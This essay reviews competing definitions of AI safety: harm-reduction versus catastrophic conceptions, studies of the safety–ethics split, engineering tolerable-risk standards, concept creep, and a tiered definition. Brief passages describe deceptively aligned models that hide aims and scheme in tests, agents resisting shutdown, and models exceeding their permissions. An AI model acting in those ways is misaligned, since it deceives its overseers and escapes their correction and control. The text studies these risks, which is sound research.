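Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask what a concept ought to mean, given the purposes it serves, rather than what it already means. They propose two purposes for a concept of AI safety. It should explain what makes the field's central research programmes parts of a single field, and help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

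The first purpose is hard to serve because safety researchers do such different work. One may be a philosopher asking whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, while another writes software that detects unusual inputs to a model. They share no methods and may never read the same papers. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the aim of preventing harm from AI connects them.

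They argue that the catastrophic definition explains the field less well, because most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. For example, interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, could help with either a biased model or a deceptive one. Similarly, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. A definition based on engineering methods would leave out the philosopher, and one broader than harm reduction would admit projects with no common aim.

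A defender of the catastrophic definition could reply that experiments on today's models count as safety research because they teach researchers how to control more dangerous models later. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this depends on the further assumption that lessons from current systems will apply to future ones. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. In practice, this would favour people who already accept the catastrophic definition.

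Their own definition has a milder form of this problem. Since it depends on a project's aim, two teams could run identical interpretability experiments, one to prevent harm and the other out of scientific curiosity, and only the first would be doing safety research. The problem is milder because almost any team can honestly name some harm its work might reduce, without accepting a disputed forecast.

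### Three imagined research communities

For the second purpose, reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, each organised around a different definition.

| Community | Projects that get priority | Experts whom politicians consult |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Scenario | Those expected to do most to reduce harm from AI | People who know how to reduce harm from AI |
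| Catastrophic Scenario | Those expected to do most to reduce catastrophic harm from future AI | People who know how to reduce that kind of harm |
| Engineering Scenario | Those expected to do most to reduce harm from AI, if they use engineering methods | Engineers who know how to reduce harm from AI |

They expect the first community to reduce harm most effectively, because the other two would pass over some projects no matter how much good they could do. They also give reasons specific to AI. Experts on social harms might have useful ideas about catastrophes, since some catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms. For example, the political disempowerment that some safety researchers fear could grow out of the damage to elections that others already study. Technical work is also easier to do and to check when the systems already exist. If safety meant only preventing future catastrophes,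 a company could talk a great deal about safety while resisting effective regulation.

The main result follows partly from how they set up the comparison. The first community chooses the best projects from the whole list, and the second from only part of it. If *v(p)* is the amount of harm that project *p* would prevent, *P* is the set of all projects and *C* is the set of catastrophe projects within it, then the largest *v(p)* in *P* must be at least as large as the largest in *C*. This would be true of any restriction on any field, provided the people choosing can tell which projects are best. But a definition determines only which projects are on the list, so a field could adopt the harm-reduction definition and still choose projects by fashion, reputation or what a few rich donors like.

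The comparison also covers only what the safety community achieves. A project the second community rejects may still go ahead in another field, as most research on algorithmic bias does now. Excluding that research from safety increases the total harm only if the other field has too little money or influence, or if useful ideas fail to cross between the two fields. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these things happen, because the boundaries of a discipline affect what researchers read, who works with whom and whom governments treat as experts. That is plausible, but the three scenarios do not establish it.

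### When institutions rank projects badly

Another calculation with invented numbers shows the effect of a wrong ranking. A funder can pay for only one of two projects. A project on AI-assisted pathogens would prevent 100 expected deaths, and a project on faulty hospital tools would prevent 60. If the funder estimates both correctly, it will choose the pathogen project under either definition.

Now suppose that the funder's reviewers trust documented harm more than forecasts, and estimate that the pathogen project would prevent only 50 deaths. A broad field would then fund the hospital project and save 60 people, while a field restricted to catastrophes would fund the pathogen project and save 100. But if the hospital project would really prevent 150 deaths, the broad field would save more people despite its reviewers' bias. The restriction helps only when it corrects a mistake the reviewers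 would otherwise make.

Reviewers can also be biased in the other direction, accepting a poorly supported guess about a catastrophe's probability because the catastrophe would be so large. A broad field with such reviewers would neglect the hospital project even when it deserved the money, and restricting the field to catastrophes would make this neglect permanent.

Limited attention makes mistakes of both kinds more likely. A reviewer comparing a project on loss of control with one on discrimination in lending has to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened and weigh deaths against unfair treatment. A panel with a few days to read hundreds of proposals cannot do this properly for each one, and will probably use shortcuts, such as whether a project's promised results are easy to measure. Reviewers in a narrower field would have to make fewer of these comparisons, an advantage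 that the three scenarios leave out.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that catastrophic risks would receive less attention in a broad field. They reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, and if it didn't, prioritizing it would make people less safe. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm. Someone who accepts a probability of extinction as high as Evan Hubinger's would probably suspect that it does, though the answer also depends on how much each project can achieve.

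This reply brings Harding and Kirk-Giannini close to the weak form of the catastrophic definition, which also counts smaller harms as safety but puts catastrophes first. The remaining disagreement is largely about how likely catastrophes are and what anyone can do about them, which a definition cannot settle. But the reply works only if the field can recognise merit. A funder that knows its reviewers undervalue unfamiliar dangers might do better to reserve part of its budget for those dangers, and another part for helping people whom AI is harming now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini claim that any way of setting priorities other than the one in their Safe Scenario is likely to be less effective, which seems too strong. Reserved budgets are still compatible with their definition, since work in every part would count as safety.

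### What safety researchers have published

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for a broad conception, but they start from the research literature rather than from what a concept is for. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage of a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from eleven influential papers. After they removed papers that were off-topic, gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, 383 remained.

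They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group, noise and outliers, covered models that fail when their data contain errors or unusual cases. Other large groups covered systems that nobody can properly monitor and systems whose designers misunderstood the requirements. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, included theoretical work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, and a few papers directly about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, a summary for a general audience, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing some risk.

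The review is good evidence that research done under the name of safety covers much more than extinction. It is weaker evidence that the field covers every harm. The search terms included "robust", a very common word in machine learning, but not "fair", "bias" or "privacy", so the search was more likely to find work on ordinary engineering than work on social harms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out most papers that had not been peer reviewed, as well as online forums such as LessWrong, where people concerned about catastrophe publish much of their work. These omissions probably lowered the share of papers about extinction.

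Their argument for a pluralistic conception rests both on the counts and on a worry that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who approach safety from other directions, misleads the public about what the field does, and makes people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that talk of extinction usefully attracts attention and money. She answers that focus has value but does damage when it crowds out other research, and that visible successes with present risks could help justify long-term spending on existential ones. She gives no measurements of crowding out, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of it in their experiments on public opinion.

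Harding and Kirk-Giannini would agree with most of these conclusions, but they do not want to tie the field as closely to engineering as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) mention both papers as attempts to settle what AI safety includes, but take no side on whether the widening of the term is progress.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

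Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from their definition that researchers who study social harms should publish in the same places as those who study catastrophic ones, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should consider safety projects that make no claim to reduce catastrophic risk. Researchers have since measured how far the field is from working this way.

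Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, which seems odd given that 51% of the authors with two or more papers were "mixed", with matches on both keyword lists.

They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. These percentages produce an overall figure of 83.1% if everyone in the calculation belongs to only one camp. The calculation therefore seems either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign each of them to one camp. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% describes fewer than half of the authors.

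An author could also be labeled "mixed" without knowing anyone in AI ethics. "Jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, was a safety keyword, and "misinformation" was an ethics keyword, so an author who tested whether jailbreaks make a model produce misinformation could qualify. The 51% may therefore overstate contact between the fields, just as the 83.1% may overstate their separation.

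Roytburg and Miller also measured how often a chain of co-authors connected two researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random, which indicates some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Part of the apparent gap between the two communities may therefore reflect how loosely ethics researchers are connected among themselves.

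### What the two literatures write about

A larger study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), examined the content of papers instead of their authors. It used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, whose share had stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of safety papers had even one sentence mentioning a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

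The large gap is partly a result of how the papers were classified. Silva and Oduro chose a deliberately narrow definition of safety, which they consider the dominant one in developers' safety policies. It covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. They defined ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, so most ethics papers would be expected to mention such harms. They normally classified a study of social bias in a language model as ethics. They did not count an abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only catastrophic risk, or "harmful content" in general.

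Under the harm-reduction definition, most of the ethics papers would also be safety papers. If all 6,408 papers in the two classes counted as safety papers, about 55% of safety papers would mention harm to people, even though the papers themselves would not have changed.

The choice of definition also explains much of the difference between this study and Roytburg and Miller's. Silva and Oduro classed as safety only 27% of the 1,882 papers in their collection that Roytburg and Miller had classed that way. They classed most of the others as reliability and explanation, or as general machine learning. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of the matched papers had the same label. Estimates of how much safety research exists, and how fast it is growing, can therefore differ greatly even when researchers count papers from the same conferences.

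Some of Silva and Oduro's findings depend less on which papers they counted as safety research. Of the 2,182 papers in their safety class, 94% relied on automated measurements and about 1% studied people. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Their collection leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears, and interpretability research may also help prevent catastrophes. Even so, the figure should worry people on both sides of the debate over the definition. The field justifies itself publicly by the risk of catastrophe but produced few conference papers directly about it. This suggests that researchers choose topics partly by what they can measure, a tendency that a broader definition would not remove.

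Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with harm to Black people. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the narrow definition accounts for some of this, so they also recorded the vocabulary papers used to describe racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three used the language of safety. This check is not fully independent, because the model that recorded the vocabulary had also received each paper's class. Several papers found that filters for toxic language and other methods of making models less harmful worked badly for speakers of African American English, and presented these results as ethics.

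This is probably the best empirical support for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view. A filter can prevent one harm and cause another, and a developer who reads only the safety literature may miss the harm it causes. Silva and Oduro go further and argue that whether a harm is called a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not measure severity, so they cannot rule out that it also matters.

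### Overlap without an agreed definition

The two literatures may be moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of which they collected from research organisations and individual researchers. They found that the two groups' language had become more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may recently have contributed by making all scientific prose more alike.

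They also found concerns that both groups shared, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The groups often approached these differently. For example, ethics researchers wanted explanations useful to a person affected by a decision, while safety researchers wanted to understand and control the model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on such problems, but do not ask the two communities to merge or adopt the same values. They are wary of leaving fairness to one group and alignment to the other, because problems that involve both, such as the toxicity filters, can be missed.

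None of these studies shows that a narrow definition of safety caused the split. Safety and ethics researchers often have different training, methods and funding, which could keep them apart under any definition. The narrow definition might have resulted from the split, if people who already worked apart came to describe their work in different terms. Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. A better test would be to follow a funder or conference that widened its definition of safety without changing its budget or reviewers, and see whether different people began to apply and work together.

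## Safety as tolerable risk, the engineers' definition

ISO/IEC Guide 51, published in 2014 for drafters of standards and confirmed in July 2025, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A system is therefore safe when its risk of harm in a stated context of use is tolerable. A hospital could apply this engineers' definition to its sepsis model.

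Every product carries some risk, so the definition requires only that the risk be tolerable. Many people take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC consider a misunderstanding. They advise drafters to avoid the word where possible, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody takes the name as a guarantee against harm. The tolerable level depends on society's values, on what engineers can achieve, and on a product's purpose and cost. It also changes over time, because people may stop accepting a risk once a cheap way to reduce it becomes available.

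In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies this tradition to AI and defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The cause can be indirect, as when a doctor follows a program's bad advice. Habli thinks that people can partly measure how likely and severe a harm is, but that whether a risk is acceptable is a social judgement. He therefore wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision.

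### Numbers in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, such as railway signalling and emergency shutdown systems. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. Engineers use a hazard analysis to decide what the equipment must do. The IEC's *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

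A risk assessment then determines how dependable this safety function has to be. The standard has four safety integrity levels. A level 1 function makes the harmful event between 10 and 100 times rarer, and each higher level multiplies that range by ten, so a level 4 function makes the event at least 10,000 times rarer. Suppose a machine without protection would kill one person every 10 years. A level 1 function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower this to one death every 800 years. Engineers cannot calculate whether that rate is tolerable, so someone has to decide what is tolerable before the engineers can choose a level.

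### A driving system

One of Habli's examples of a hazard is a system misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a system that drives cars on motorways, and has to assess this hazard. The numbers below are invented.

The manufacturer first defines the context of use, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which the system will drive. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written in 2023 for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf points out that a system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Guide 51 also requires the manufacturer to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as drivers looking at their phones despite instructions to watch the road.

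After identifying the hazards, the manufacturer estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm. Likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often exposure leads to the dangerous event, and whether anyone can still prevent the injury. Suppose 10,000 cars each pass 50 of these signs in fog every year, for a total of 500,000 exposures. If the system misreads one sign in 1,000, it will misread 500 a year. If the driver or the emergency brakes prevent an injury in 99 of every 100 misreadings, five crashes a year will injure someone. If society tolerates only one such crash every ten years, the risk is 50 times too high.

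ISO/IEC say manufacturers should reduce risk by changing the design first, then adding guards, and only then relying on warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. The manufacturer could redesign the system to return control to the driver before the car enters fog. If this worked 95% of the time, injury crashes would fall to one every four years. A stored map of speed limits could catch four in five of the remaining misreadings, leaving one crash every 20 years, which is tolerable. The manufacturer must also check that these changes have not created another intolerable risk, since a car that suddenly hands control to a distracted driver in fog could cause other crashes.

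The last step is to document the argument. Many industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the method in 1965. The manufacturer's safety case would include the tests with road signs, the assumption that fog does not affect the map, and the risk that remains. If drivers turned out to spend twice as long in fog as expected, the manufacturer would have to revise the safety case.

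### A general-purpose chatbot

Almost every step is harder for a chatbot, beginning with the context of use. If a supplier does not state an intended use, ISO/IEC define it by "generally understood patterns of usage". For a chatbot, these include homework, programming, medical questions and late-night conversation. The users include children and people in a mental-health crisis. Khlaaf argues that this lack of a defined operating domain has made the risk of general-purpose models "intractable" to evaluate. She notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. She recommends assessing each application of a model separately.

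The tolerable level of risk varies between applications. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, gives the example that people accept very different levels and kinds of harm in education than in healthcare. A student can ask a chatbot for tutoring and medical advice in the same conversation, so the chatbot's developer cannot set one tolerable level of risk for the whole product.

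Nobody can write a complete list of hazards. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, explains that conventional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". This method fails when users invent the tasks. Chatbots have the same problem, because their users also invent the tasks.

Estimating likelihood is difficult even for a hazard that everyone recognises. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports tests of nine widely used chatbots with simulated users who had various psychiatric vulnerabilities. Whether a chatbot behaved worryingly depended on the combination of the user's vulnerability and what the user wanted from the conversation. The risk usually built up over several messages, so a developer that tested only single replies would miss much of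 it. Because the users were simulated, the tests cannot show how often real people come to harm. Habli observes that a company that builds a product on someone else's model often cannot examine the model or its training data closely enough to estimate the risk.

The developer also has trouble following the preferred order for reducing risk. It cannot remove all dangerous knowledge by design, because the training data are too vast to clean completely, so it depends heavily on guards, such as a program that detects when a conversation is becoming dangerous and changes the reply before the user sees it. Guards can also create new risks. A chatbot that refused every question about medicine doses might fail someone who had just taken too many tablets.

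Developers have started to use safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, criticises how they do it. The paper says that work on safety cases for frontier models focuses mostly on whether a finished model behaves badly in tests shortly before release. It argues that aircraft engineers make planes safe through decisions taken throughout development, and do not infer safety only from test flights without a crash. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety cases among several methods that researchers and companies have adapted for general-purpose AI, and warns that not all of these methods will suit every developer.

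Despite these difficulties, the procedure still has limited use. A developer can choose a narrower situation, such as an adult who mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks about medicines, and use records of real conversations to estimate how often it occurs. That assessment covers only situations somebody has thought of, so the chatbot's total risk remains unknown. In the engineers' sense, then, a developer might be able to show that a chatbot is safe for a particular use, but calling it simply "safe" has no clear meaning.

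### Concept creep

The procedure can be applied to whatever harms people choose to include, and in AI that list has grown. Fearnley and Habli call this "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, bullying meant deliberate, repeated aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, including single or unintentional acts.

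Fearnley and Habli start from the meaning of safety in safety science, which covers harm to people's health, property and the environment. In AI, they argue, the concept has expanded to new kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring and damage to democracy. It has also expanded to less severe harms to emotional wellbeing, including anxiety and compulsive use of social media. They attribute this largely to the technology, since a chatbot can hold personal conversations with people everywhere, whereas a nuclear power station was a fairly closed system with well-understood ways of failing.

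Existential risk is an awkward example of sideways creep, because human extinction is the most severe possible harm to human health and so fits the old definition. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. Both are new concerns for safety engineers.

Their baseline already includes death, bodily injury and severe psychological injury such as trauma, so a chatbot that encourages a user's suicide or makes a severe crisis worse is a safety problem without any widening of the concept. Low mood or mild loneliness would count only after the downward creep to milder harms. Habli, however, describes psychological harm as a fairly recent addition to a field that concentrated on physical damage.

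Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the change. Assessors consider more of the ways AI can do harm, including how risks interact and which trade-offs they involve. Developers who write safety cases have to state more clearly which harms they have reduced, to what level and for whom. These benefits are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

Fearnley and Habli list conflict within the field and an overloaded concept as costs of this creep in the meaning of safety. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers dislike the inclusion of existential risk because they do not want to be associated with longtermism, a movement that gives great moral weight to the distant future. Fearnley and Habli also warn that blurring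 safety with other good qualities makes it easier for a company to present a more capable model as a safer one. They do not call the creep good or bad overall, but they ask everyone to state which conception of safety they are using.

In another paper, *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues (2025) recommend adding psychological harms to safety but leaving out systemic ones, which they think current safety methods cannot handle. An engineer can at least ask how likely a product is to cause depression in a certain kind of user, but would struggle to work out one chatbot's share of a decline in democracy. This is a good reason for engineers to leave systemic harms to other experts, but it does not show that those harms matter less.

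### Alignment, reliability and security

A system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a requirement, a statement of what the system should do, and that safety concerns the harm the system may cause even while doing it. For instance, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could move into the correct lane as its passenger wished and still cause a crash.

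Many alignment researchers would object that human values include not hurting bystanders. Khlaaf answers that systems built with good intentions still cause unexpected harm, so they need a risk assessment anyway. She is right that alignment and safety are different concepts. But alignment can still reduce risk, and it may be the most important way to do so when a system is too capable for people to supervise closely.

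Reliability means consistently meeting a specification, and the specification may be dangerous. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. A faulty specification was the main cause of 44% of them. More than 60% of the failures, including those caused by faults in design and installation, were present before the equipment entered service. Equipment could have followed some of the faulty specifications perfectly and still hurt someone. Conversely, a railway signal that often turns red by mistake is unreliable, but it mostly delays trains.

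*AI Safety vs. AI Security* distinguishes safety from security by whether anyone intends the harm. Its examples are a car that drives safely but is easy to hack, and a medical system that protects its data well but gives biased advice. Khlaaf instead distinguishes them by the direction of the harm, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from the world.

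These definitions differ on how to classify asking a model for help with a biological weapon. If the distinction depends on intention, this is a security problem, because the user is malicious. It is a safety problem by Khlaaf's test, because the model helps to harm the world outside it. It is also a safety problem under Guide 51 if the developer could reasonably foresee the misuse, and developers who test for this misuse have foreseen it.

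Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, claims that much of what AI companies call safety is security. His main examples are frontier safety frameworks, policies in which developers name the capabilities that trigger extra safeguards. He argues that safety depends on the risk society tolerates across a whole system, including its users, and that the work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security enforces a boundary its owner chose, often around a single component, and has no natural stopping point because attackers adapt. Under the frameworks, developers set their own thresholds and mostly check whether the model stays within them. Singhal accepts that this can lower real risks, for example by keeping a model away from dangerous tools, but denies that it establishes safety.

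His complaint about tolerable risk has independent support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had not defined "severe harm" and had left itself to decide what level of risk was "acceptable". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* compares the capability levels in such frameworks to safety integrity levels, but notes that safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, while AI developers set their own.

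However, a safety assessment without a proper risk tolerance is incomplete but still a safety assessment. Developers set thresholds for biological weapons because people outside the company could die, which makes the thresholds a matter of safety by Khlaaf's test. She also found the opposite confusion, in which safety work is given a security name. In cybersecurity, "red teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for searching a model for harmful outputs, which she considers safety work. Singhal is right that a model can stay within its developer's limits while the wider system remains unsafe, but his claim that the frameworks belong to security rather than safety depends on a definition of security that other writers do not share.

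### Theoretical work on advanced AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that defining the field by engineering methods would leave out important work. Their examples include philosophical work on whether agents would seek power, attempts to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. They add that traditional safety engineering has never dealt with harms like those that autonomous AI agents could cause.

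This is a sound objection to a field that admits only engineers, but it does not apply to the definition in Guide 51, which describes when a system is safe without restricting how people find out. Much of the theoretical work also fits into the engineers' procedure. Theorists who argue that agents would resist being switched off are identifying a hazard, and a licensing scheme is a way of reducing risk. Some safety engineers already take a wide view. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that nobody can make an AI system safe through model design alone, and that the analysis must include the people the system affects and the institutions around it.

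Feakins, Habli and Morgan tested the limits of these methods by sketching a safety case for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in testing while hiding other aims. Their overall claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, and they support it with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. They also cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, used a new training method to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer would call the remaining scheming a residual risk, which somebody must accept or reduce further, but the rate of scheming in tests is not the probability of a catastrophe. The sketch shows that engineers can organise an argument about such a model, but not that the argument would succeed.

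The methods fit advanced AI worst when it comes to calculating risk. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop once further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm really is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies any expense, and the developer could never stop. Counting only the deaths of people now alive makes the calculation possible again. Someone must still estimate the probability, and with no past cases to count, the estimate will rest largely on the theoretical work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to protect.

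## A definition in levels

A definition in levels is based on the premise that engineers can at best show that a chatbot is safe for particular uses. It divides AI safety into several levels, one for each class of harm. Each level has six parts: the harm, the people who suffer it, how it comes about, a test, a threshold and a responsible body. A model gets a separate result at each level and no overall result.

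The definition here has four levels: harmful replies to a person at risk, help with cyberattacks, help with weapons, and loss of human control. It is reconstructed from proposals by several writers and officials, none of whom uses exactly these four levels with all six parts. The tests and thresholds in the table are examples, and the bodies it names are only candidates.

| | Self-harm level | Cyber level | Weapons level | Control level |
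|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Suicide, self-injury or a worse crisis | Stolen data, lost money, interrupted services | Mass deaths and injuries | Damage by a system that people cannot reliably direct or stop |
| Who suffers it | The user, and people close to the user | Owners and users of the attacked systems | The public, possibly in many countries | Anyone the system's actions reach |
| Route | A conversation that encourages self-harm or misses a warning sign | A person uses the model to break into computers | A person uses the model to make or obtain a weapon | The model exceeds its permissions, with no attacker needed |
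| Test | Clinicians score long simulated conversations | Testers attack a sealed network with and without the model | Novices plan harmless substitute tasks with and without the model | The model gets tasks it cannot finish within its permissions |
| Threshold | A maximum rate of dangerous replies | A maximum uplift over existing tools | No meaningful uplift | No serious breach that monitoring fails to stop |
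| Responsible body | A health or consumer-safety regulator | A national cybersecurity agency | A government body with access to secret weapons knowledge | A testing institute independent of the developer |

A model can pass the weapons level and fail the self-harm level, or the reverse, so neither is a more advanced form of the other. The model has to satisfy *r*ᵢ ≤ *t*ᵢ at each level *i* separately, where *r*ᵢ is its result and *t*ᵢ is the highest result that level allows. Averaging the results would be meaningless, because one may be a rate of dangerous replies and another a ratio between two groups of testers.

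### Lists of risks and scales of severity

A list of risks is a different tool from a definition in levels. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) describes the largest such list, the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. A developer can use it to check for risks it has overlooked. But a list doesn't set a standard a model must meet before release, or specify who is entitled to object.

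The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* is a severity scale. It rates the incidents in a public database in 13 categories of harm, with five grades in each, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". This helps people compare incidents afterwards. It is less useful for prevention, because two incidents with the same grade can need entirely different tests to catch the danger in advance. For example, a clinician might have foreseen the death of a person after months of conversation with a chatbot, while a security specialist might have foreseen a death caused by an attacker disabling a hospital's computers.

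Developers also use severity to decide which dangers to manage at all. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Stamos (2026) says that OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A chatbot could worsen hundreds of crises without approaching either threshold. On a single scale, self-harm would always rank far below a biological weapon, and a busy developer might never get to it. Giving self-harm its own threshold and regulator allows it to be addressed without being ranked against weapons.

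Severity still matters within each level, since somebody has to decide how many dangerous replies are too many. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, separates sorting risks from grading their severity. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its applications, and secondary effects, and puts its grading principles in an appendix. A definition in levels could also grade severity separately. The cyber level, for example, could have several grades, each with stronger safeguards than the last.

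The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives another reason to treat harms separately. It covers five risk areas, from criminal misuse to existential risk, and recommends different responses depending on how urgent and serious the harm is. It calls for prompt containment of harms that are frequent and spread quickly, and long-term monitoring of those that build up slowly. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities and set thresholds before anyone uses the model. By this reasoning, the self-harm level needs continuous checks on real conversations, while most of the work at the weapons level has to be done before release.

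### The case for levels

Stamos, who teaches at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, advocates defining AI safety as "the broad umbrella covering all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm". He divides it into four kinds of problem by who or what causes the harm: an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, such as a misaligned superhuman system; a system that has an accident, such as a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian; a person using AI as a tool, as in deepfake fraud; and the widespread adoption of AI, which could cause mass unemployment.

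He then checks ten well-known frameworks against these four kinds. In his table, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover existential risks and misuse but not accidents or effects on society. A company could therefore follow its framework fully and still sell a product that injures people through an ordinary malfunction.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reaches a similar view from records of actual harm. She used more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database to identify six ways in which AI leads to harm, then checked them against a random sample of 200. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and use of a system in an unsuitable setting. She concludes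 that "a one-size-fits-all approach to harm prevention will fall short". For instance, security measures that may prevent misuse do not prevent harm from a system that works as designed but is used in an unsuitable setting.

American policy is closer to the table. In a draft guideline, NIST quotes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which listed help with weapons, powerful cyber operations and evasion of human control as separate dangers of advanced models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation or regulation, covers the same three dangers. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly publish hazard levels within six months, with the safeguards required at each level. These levels are degrees of danger, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that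 handle pathogens, and none covers self-harm. Federal examiners would work inside the companies but deal only with national security.

Adding that fourth level lets a single word cover the whole field. People who work on suicide prevention and people who work on weapons are both trying to stop AI from injuring or killing someone. Yudkowsky and Aguirre wanted separate names for separate concerns, but with levels, both groups can share the word "safety" and still say which kind they mean. People do have to name the level, because otherwise a ministry that pays only for weapons tests could go on calling its programme "AI safety".

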